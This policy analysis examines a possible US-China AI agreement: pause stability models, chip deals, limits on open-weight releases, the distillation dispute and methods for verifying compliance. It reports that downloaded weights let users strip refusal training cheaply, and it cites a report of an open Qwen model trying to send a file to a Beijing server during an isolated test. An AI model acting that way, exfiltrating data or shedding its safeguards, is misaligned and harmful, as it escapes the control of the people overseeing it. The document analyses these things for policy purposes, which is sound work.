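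| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Expected detections per month needed | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the payoff in the last column falls below 1.0, and both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts through month 31.8. The model stops there because it assumes a 36-month pause, and after that the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree.

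Gan assumed, rather than measured, the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and a fixed 12-month window for cheating by the leader, and some of these assumptions strongly affect the results. The agreement lasts 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months, and also if the leader needs two months to restart. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing looks so dangerous that the leader would not actually restart, and the follower knows this.

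The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months is overtaken and still reaches the final level of capability first. The monitoring costs include only resources, not the secrets an inspector might learn.

The general result is more convincing than the dates. As long as research compute keeps growing, a follower can catch up with a paused leader faster each month. That is a problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years.

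### Why parity could make a pause harder

Rough equality usually makes arms limits acceptable, as it did for the missile ceilings of the 1970s. But Gan's model suggests that equal compute can also make an AI pause harder to enforce. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even without copying anything, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's standard monitoring cost, the two countries could never start a pause, although at half that cost they could.

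If their models are also equally good, a side that cheats is ahead from the first day. Whether an agreement is possible, and how long it lasts, then depends on how long a lead the cheating side needs before the other can no longer recover. If six months is enough, no agreement is possible at the standard cost. If it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

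The two views are compatible because they concern different stages of a deal. Parity makes a deal easier to sign, but after signing, a wide gap gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. Gan's model contains some of each effect. Equal stakes help, because if the leader expects 55% of the control over AI instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only 10.8 months. Equal compute, however, shortens the window.

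Nuclear parity caused less trouble because a secret advance would have achieved less. A country that hid a hundred extra missiles still could not have attacked without suffering retaliation. Fearon thinks this mutual vulnerability would survive advanced AI. If so, a lead would have to be long to be decisive, and parity would be fairly safe. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, an agreement between equals would be much riskier.

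Offering China chips in exchange for accepting a pause could make it more willing to sign, but if Chinese companies can divert the chips to research, the US would have less time to respond. A promise by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader avoids this problem, because both gain more from cooperating and neither gets better at cheating. In Gan's example, this promise extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

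### Staging, renewal, indexing and reopening

Negotiators can try to keep the balance from shifting too far at once. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which two states never fight over a source of power if they can transfer it in small enough pieces. In Powell's version, war is certain only if one transfer shifts the odds by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points in the earlier example.

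This supports delivering chips in instalments. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Delivering the same number over several years would shift the balance less with each delivery.

But in Fearon's result, peace lasts because the declining side gives in every time. Each new demand is just small enough that the declining side prefers conceding to resisting. Washington could likewise find that no single Chinese breach justified ending the deal, and keep delivering chips until it had delivered them all.

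Short renewable terms limit how much either side can lose before it can leave. In Gan's model, cheating cannot succeed if the planned restart comes before the follower catches up. A first pause could therefore last almost 12 months and a second about eight and a half, but later ones would have to be shorter. Each renewal would also let both governments demand more, as the rare-earth truce already does. Companies would hesitate to build factories or data centres that depended on the next extension. Gan notes that repeated renewal could also encourage cooperation, because each side would have future benefits to lose, but his model does not include this.

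An indexed ceiling adjusts by formula instead of by negotiation. Rhodium points out that tying the ceiling to Chinese chips gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, since each Chinese advance also forces Washington to loosen its controls. Suppose the best American chip scores 100 and Washington allows sales to China of chips scoring up to 20. If the best American chip improves to 200, a ceiling fixed at 20 falls from a fifth of the best to a tenth. A ceiling set at a fifth of the best American chip rises to 40 whatever Huawei does, so Beijing gains no extra access by speeding Huawei up. American opponents would object that China received better chips every year without making any new concession.

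A ceiling tied to the gap between models would be easier to manipulate. A Chinese developer could hold back its best model to seem further behind, and estimates of the lag already differ by several months. Gan's model suggests a deeper problem, because the gap stays constant during a pause while the response window shrinks. Limiting the growth of research compute would be a better way to keep the window open, since the window would stop shrinking if that compute stopped growing. The United States would then give up most of the new research capacity it expects from Nvidia, and inspectors would have to check that chips for serving customers were not used for research.

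Reopening clauses let either side ask for new terms after a listed event, such as Huawei producing a certain amount of compute or American magnet factories reaching a certain output. They resemble the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this as a way to remove the rivals' reason for preventive war. But a clause can only require the two governments to talk, and the side that has become stronger would still bargain from that strength, as its rival feared when signing the deal.

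The London Naval Treaty of 1936 avoided part of this difficulty by stating in advance when its signatories could exceed its limits. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons unless a country outside the treaty built larger ones. In 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was doing so, Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The clause kept the three countries within the treaty but did not slow battleship building.

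## Chinese open-weight models as something to bargain over

A deal about open-weight models is much harder to adjust than a trade of chips for magnets. Either side can slow its deliveries of chips or magnets if the trade stops suiting it, but a company can't withdraw weights it has published. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing could directly reduce a danger that worries American officials by promising to keep some future models closed.

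### Why Washington might want restraint

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter requests and close suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the filters and can remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This training takes little compute because the model already has the skills needed to comply.

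Domino Theory reports that Bessent wants a protocol that keeps AI models away from "nonstate actors". But an open release makes a model available to all of them at once. The cost of hardware gives some protection. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its newest model as "3T-class", or roughly three trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, the parameters would take up 1.5 terabytes, so a user would need at least 11 H200 chips just to hold them, which would cost $330,000 at $30,000 a chip. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running such a model at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware. But a criminal group could rent the chips by the hour or use a smaller model.

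The concern is mainly about future models, since American and British testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best models at hacking.

### What China gains from publishing

Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). One user or program can download a model many times, so these figures overstate the number of users. But developers have built more than 300,000 other models from Qwen, and Alibaba can learn from their improvements without paying for them.

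Webster adds that people who use Qwen may buy more from Chinese cloud companies, and that attention from an open release helps start-ups find investors and staff. Chan (2026) describes developers from Japan to Africa building on Chinese models, which supports Beijing's claim to be helping poorer countries. The models also put pressure on American prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

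Open release also suits companies that are short of chips. Webster points out that they struggle to serve users while training the next model. When users run a model on their own hardware, the developer needs fewer chips for inference. A promise to keep weights closed would therefore burden a Chinese company more than an American one with plenty of chips.

### The latest releases and signs of restraint

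| Model | Launch | Weights | Comparison with closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Spring 2026 | Published | Eight months behind by the US government's estimate, three to six by DeepSeek's |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Alibaba promised them for the following week | Similar to frontier models at lower cost, according to Alibaba |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Published by 5 November | Scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index; Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 |
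| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | Slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on one coding test and well behind on another |

Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier than any previous model that was open-weight or about to become so. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot published the weights within two weeks of the launch. Newer American models have reopened a gap of 11 to 12 points.

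Alibaba is less willing to publish its model weights than it was in the summer. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, reports that Alibaba would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that its successor, Qwen4-Max, is the same size but closed. Alibaba may simply want more revenue, as closed American companies do.

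Both Alibaba and Moonshot also say they have limited how much their models can help attackers. Alibaba removed training data that would improve attack skills but kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Removing such data should work better than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill. But finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so a good defensive model will remain somewhat useful to attackers.

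Chinese officials are considering restrictions of their own. *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Separately, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of regulation in May. Developers would only have to register basic open tools, more advanced tools would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or within China. Analysts cited in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that regulation might soon change.

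It hadn't come by November, when Moonshot published its best model. In a speech on 17 July, Xi called on China to "encourage open source and openness", but also to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead officials to restrict open models, because they already control China's internet well enough. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for restrictions.

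The July talks weaken one argument for offering Beijing concessions, which is Mallaby's worry that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but release it abroad. The officials at those talks were discussing how to keep the best models from foreigners. If Beijing does this to protect a national asset, Washington will get much of what it wants without giving anything in return.

### Four possible terms

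One option is to require developers to keep weights closed for models above a capability threshold. A threshold based on general ability would be easy to state, but it would block many harmless uses and become outdated, because a score that looks alarming in 2026 may be ordinary in 2028. A threshold based on skill at hacking or developing biological weapons would address the danger more directly. It would also let a company remove dangerous skills and still publish, which would reward what Moonshot and Alibaba say they are doing. Testers would have to try to restore those skills by retraining the model before scoring it, because an attacker would do the same.

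The two governments could instead require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot's schedule suggests a practical way to do this. The company sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights, so American testers could have bought access and examined the model without Moonshot's help. But they could not have retrained it without the weights, so they might have underestimated the danger.

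Tests also do little unless someone can stop a release, and neither country would readily give the other that power. Even allies have trouble with testing before release. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its newest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A more realistic term would let each government decide whether its own companies can release their models but require it to share the test results.

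A delay would be easier to accept. Developers could be required to wait six months between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. During that time, software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers could run it freely. Under this rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would have stayed closed until late April 2027. Moonshot could still have sold access, though its shortage of chips would have limited how much. A delay works less well against biological weapons, because six months is too short to prepare vaccines and hospitals for a new disease.

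Any of these terms could apply equally to American open models, such as Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December as an alternative to Chinese ones. Beijing would almost certainly insist on equal terms, because it claims that all countries have equal rights in AI. Trump and Xi already prefer identical promises. In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

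But a high threshold, even if it applied equally to both countries, would at first restrict mainly Chinese companies, because the best open models are Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling more capable closed models. An equal ceiling on compute would have the reverse effect, at first limiting only the United States. An agreement with both limits might therefore be fairer than one with either alone, though also harder to negotiate.

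Of the four terms, a delay combined with a threshold for dangerous skills looks most workable. It would not affect most open models, and Chinese companies would give up less than under a permanent ban. It is unclear whether either government could check compliance, though any publication of weights would at least be public.

### What to pay, and whom

Keeping weights closed increases a Chinese company's need for inference chips, so inference compute is the natural thing for Washington to offer in return. Washington could use the licences required under the November 2026 rule to let companies that comply rent it in data centres abroad, and cut off their access after a breach.

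But the punishment would be temporary, even though publication can't be undone. Suppose a company would gain $300 million by publishing a model, and access to rented compute is worth $50 million a month to it. The company has a reason to comply while more than six months of the agreement remain. Once less than six months remain, it would gain more by publishing, even if it lost the compute. A required delay would reduce this problem, because the gain from publishing falls as the model ages. Renewing the agreement regularly would also help, since the company would have future compute to lose.

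Beijing can keep this promise better than most. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop companies from publishing weights. The Ministry of Commerce led the July meetings and oversees export rules, so it could administer a release limit through the licensing system it uses for minerals. Companies can only promise for themselves, and if Alibaba withheld its weights, Moonshot could win its users. An employee might also leak the weights, and officials at the July meetings discussed treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under China's national security law.

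Developers might move to other countries to escape the limit. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved abroad, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, which suggests that Beijing would try to stop such moves. The two governments have less control over foreign companies such as Mistral in France, which also publishes weights. If a company in a third country published a model above the threshold, criminals could use it even though Chinese and American companies had given up the benefits of publishing theirs.

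Washington and Beijing could write an escape clause like the one in the 1936 naval treaty, allowing both to publish models as capable as any released by an outsider. That would be fair to their companies but wouldn't contain the danger. They could instead make other countries' access to chips conditional on accepting the limit. No third country is close to China in compute, so this might work for several years. Allies would resent it, though, especially if American companies were still selling closed models of the same ability.

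### The dispute over distillation

The US government objects to both how Chinese companies make their models and how they release them. According to Fudan University researchers, the White House science office in the spring of 2026 accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on American models' answers.

American officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. They warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

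On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took the accusation further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American firms' ban on Chinese customers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and collected the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, which are especially useful for training. The agencies said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

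The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Their public account doesn't prove that, because it doesn't break down the billions of tokens by company or show how much any model improved. The agencies also got dates wrong, saying DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although those models came out in August and September 2025. One model on Moonshot's list, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download. Anthropic has separately accused seven Chinese developers of campaigns against Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures don't measure distillation's overall role either.

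China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, Chen and Li report in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

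The charge of a double standard is partly fair. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) shows that American developers also build products on Chinese models. But those who build on published weights are using what the developer chose to give away. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and a company that uses resellers to hide its identity presumably knows this. Distillation itself is legal, so the better complaint is about deception and broken contracts.

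The size of distillation's role in narrowing the gap matters for a bargain. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan agrees that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and points to original methods in Chinese research papers.

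A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents shows that distillation has become routine in Chinese industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. But many of the documents concern smaller models for specific tasks, so they are weaker evidence about the most capable models.

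Even a small amount of distilled data can matter, because developers often use it late in training to teach specific skills. But distillation can't easily explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly scored above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It is probably an important shortcut for Chinese developers rather than the main source of their ability. American companies could test this by blocking distillation. If the Chinese lag then grew by many months while chips and staff stayed the same, the American official would be right.

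### Restraint in distillation for paid access

China could agree to limit distillation in return for paid access to American models. American companies would sell to named Chinese customers, and Beijing would shut down the resellers in China and punish companies that used false accounts. Negotiators could start from the willingness of Chinese officials in Chengdu to act against theft. They could define the offence as deception, so Beijing would not have to condemn distillation itself.

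Some Chinese developers would want such access. The American agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software. But Alibaba banned employees from using Claude Code as of 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Beijing might also worry that Washington could cut off access at any time, as it can with chips.

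The main difficulty is that a paying customer can also save answers. An American company could look for unusually heavy use and for questions that resemble training exercises, but a careful customer could spread its questions over many ordinary tasks. The swap would therefore work better for finished services, such as checking a bank's software for flaws, than for open-ended use of a frontier model. American companies would have to judge whether knowing their customers' names was worth giving those customers easier access.

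Washington also has less reason to offer concessions for restraint if American companies can enforce it themselves. The agencies advise the companies to share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected. Public accusations also have a drawback. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argued in May that portraying Chinese progress as dependent on illicit extraction would make technical safety talks harder.

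### The case against bargaining over release

Some critics would leave open-weight models out of negotiations. They value openness partly because outsiders can examine a published model. According to Stan, the Canadian company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Researchers are more likely to find such behaviour when they can run a model on their own machines.

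Open models also give customers an alternative to expensive American models. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Werdmuller (2026) argues in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that customers can switch between models easily, so a developer can't rely on the model alone to keep them. If the two governments limited open releases, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some of their cheapest competitors and could charge more. American officials would then be making concessions to Beijing partly for the benefit of companies that lobby them.

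Users in other countries would have no say in such a deal, although many depend on open models. When Washington restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. A hospital in Kenya that relied on Fable would have suddenly lost access to it, but could have kept using a copy of Qwen that ran on its own computers.

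These objections are strong against a limit on general ability, which would take useful models from millions of people to stop a few criminals, but weaker against a limit on models that remain dangerous after testers try to retrain them. The hospital doesn't need a model that can break into a power station, and researchers could still examine one under supervision. But the governments would have to resist lowering the threshold to protect American sales or keep Chinese technology at home, and both have shown an interest in doing so.

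## Which promises each side could check

Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, but most promises in an AI deal are harder to check because they concern what happens inside data centres and laboratories. Verification means gathering enough evidence to be reasonably confident that the other side is keeping its promises, usually by making violations likely to be detected.

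### What an observer could see

The timings in this table are rough estimates and assume that each method works as intended.

| Promise | What an observer could see | Means | How soon a breach would show | Could the effect be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver chips | Shipments | Customs and sales records | At the next delivery date | Yes, by delivering late |
| Keep chips at declared sites | Serial numbers and locations | Registries, inspections, signals from the chips | Days with signals, months with inspections alone | Mostly, if inspectors find the chips |
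| Limit a site's electricity | Cooling equipment, power drawn | Satellites, meters, utility records | Hours with meters, weeks or months with satellites | Yes, by switching machines off |
| Limit the size of training runs | What the chips are doing | Logs, devices on or beside chips, resident inspectors | During the run with constant monitoring, otherwise afterwards | Not once someone has copied the model |
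| Keep weights closed | A public download | The internet | The same day, unless the transfer is private | No |
| Limit training data | Records of what went into a model | Audits of logs | After training, if at all | Only by withdrawing the model |
| Stop certain research | Staff, code and experiments | Interviews, whistleblowers, code reviews, intelligence | Months, years or never | No, because researchers remember |

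Promises about chips are the easiest to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that American officials could use within about a year. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective but costly and invasive. Officials could instead pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so a few such requests would cause little disruption.

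A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network.

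The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

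Promises about data and research are much harder to check. Researchers have proposed ways to prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model, but these methods are not ready to use. Even with full records, inspectors would have to decide what counts as a forbidden improvement to the data.

### Methods that exist and methods that need years of work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that test results come from the right model. Governments could begin the first task immediately by registering chips and sending inspectors to count them, if each let the other's inspectors in. In 2024, chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away.

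That seems to conflict with Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about a year because the two papers consider different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which a method can do even if some smugglers get around it. Scher and Thiergart ask whether a method would work against a government prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating. A system good enough for export licences may therefore be too weak for a treaty.

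Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring what chips do by placing a secure processor beside each one, in a casing that reveals or prevents tampering. They estimate that a version for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. A simpler option is to restrict the links between groups of chips. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with chips outside the group. They could still run models that answer users' questions, but their outside links would be too slow for them to join a large training run.

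*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal a breach that the others missed.

| Layer | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Some exist, but versions that rivals could trust need more research |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Need development and testing |
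| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Need development, and trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Already in use |

The layers that are ready rely on people. Nobody knows how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also study only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which covers training a frontier model but leaves out many smaller experiments.

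*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on particular kinds of research. Governments could easily introduce interviews, whistleblower programmes and signed statements from employees. AI systems could also review a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep most of its secrets from human inspectors. But governments would first need to know that the reviewing system was competent and that the company had shown it everything.

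Whistleblowers need a reason to take the risk. The American securities regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, as Fang (2026) reports in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. An engineer who exposed a secret state project in China would risk much more than a job, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family as well.

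Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Many important AI ideas began with experiments that needed little computing, although researchers usually need much more to find out whether an idea works at scale. Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people, leaving fewer who could report it. The verification methods that are ready today would become less useful, perhaps before technical methods are ready to replace them.

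### From megawatts to chips

Outsiders can check a data centre by estimating how much electricity it uses. Nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is usually visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat they can remove. From this they calculate IT power, which covers the computers and their networks but not the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger has 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

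Dividing that figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts for 384 Ascend 910C chips, or about 1,460 watts each, so 170 MW would run about 117,000 of them. Each is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so they would equal about 92,000 H100s. That is reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000, which assumes some of the chips are older 910Bs.

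The same electricity could run very different amounts of computing.

| If 170 MW ran | Power per chip | Likely number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,460 watts | 117,000 | 92,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,780 watts | 96,000 | 47,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,220 watts | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The figures for the 950DT come from Epoch AI's forecast for a new building at Horinger, where 76,000 of these chips would add 135 MW. The H100 itself draws 700 watts, and the table includes another 74% for the rest of the equipment, which is Epoch AI's usual allowance when it lacks exact figures.

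Newer American chips widen the range. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a Google site in Nebraska will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW in 2028. At that rate, 170 MW would support about 389,000 H100 equivalents, more than eight times as many as with the 950DT. An inspector who knew only a site's megawatts could therefore badly misjudge its computing power, but could often infer which chips it uses from its owner and opening date.

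The power estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means 121 to 238 MW, enough to power about 84,000 to 164,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Satellites can reveal new computing capacity long before it is running. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. But while an image shows roughly how much computing a site could do, it can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

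National electricity statistics would help much less than records from individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling, which is less than 1% of China's generating capacity. Large sites are much easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute that matters gets smaller. Epoch AI's database of data centres covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, although governments have better satellites and other sources.

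Electricity may be more useful in a deal as evidence than as something to trade. China can't send its surplus power to American data centres, but it could share meter readings from its own data centres. The readings would reveal far less than the code or data inside, and the United States could check them against satellite images, which don't require China's permission.

### When inspection reveals too much

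More access would settle many of these doubts, but it could also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control, because a country will limit its weapons only if it can see whether its rival is doing the same.

In their model, one country may cheat by arming in secret while the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most that the deal can offer as a reward for complying, and *G* is what successful cheating would gain compared with being punished. If cheating itself costs almost nothing, the country complies only when

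λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ*G*/*S*

The faster cheating can succeed, the larger the share of attempts monitoring must catch. If *G* is five times *S*, monitoring must catch at least 44% of attempts when cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 71% when the chance is 15%.

The inspecting country also learns more from closer monitoring, and at some point it would gain more by using that information against its rival than by keeping the deal. This puts an upper limit on τ. If that limit is below the level needed to deter cheating, no inspection arrangement works for both countries.

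Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed Washington would use what they learned to overthrow him. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Arms limits worked better where countries could count weapons without entering each other's facilities, as with large warships between the world wars and missiles in SALT I.

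This problem is especially severe for model weights, because an inspector who copied them would have the model itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models inside secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets to the other, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Open-weight models avoid the problem because their weights are already public. Americans can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese inspectors would need special access to examine a closed American model as thoroughly.

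Chip designs are nearly as sensitive. Before Beijing trusted an Nvidia chip to report on its own activity, it would want to know that the chip had no hidden functions. It could scan the chip and compare it with the design files, but those files describe much of what makes American chips better. If Americans examined Huawei's chips in the same way, they might learn which manufacturing problems Huawei hadn't solved and which tools to restrict next.

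Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a closed state more than an open one, because they may reveal corruption or discontent as well as weapons. That would make Beijing more reluctant than Washington to admit inspectors to similar sites. But American companies have more valuable models and chip designs to lose.

Better monitoring technology may not solve this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a modest agreement in which both countries declare large training runs in advance but may still carry them out. Even that agreement could reveal how quickly a country can bring its chips together and which sites do military work. Later AI systems could piece together more from the same records, so a government has to consider what its rival might eventually learn from them. If it shares less as a result, the other side has more doubts and asks for more access.

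Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they collected and kept. He says it is still conjecture that this would work against a government, and no system could stop intelligence agencies from drawing on other sources. But governments can also choose how much doubt to accept. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals that expect deception more willing to risk intensive inspections.

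### Who would face most of the inspections

Scher and Thiergart sketch a future in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, so most of the monitoring takes place there. Having most of the chips in one country makes verification simpler, but American companies would have to accept most of the inspectors.

A sampling calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China, as Epoch AI's figures suggest. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random and check that each chip is there. They want a 95% chance of noticing if 20,000 chips have gone missing from either country's declared sites.

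| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 14.4 million | 2 million |
| Share missing | 0.14% | 1% |
| Checks needed | About 2,160 | About 300 |

Inspectors would need about seven times as many checks in the United States as in China to have the same chance of detecting a given number of missing chips. If they looked instead for 1% missing from each country's stock, they would need about 300 checks in each. But 1% of the American stock is 144,000 chips, so China could object that this standard would let the United States hide about seven times as many chips as China could.

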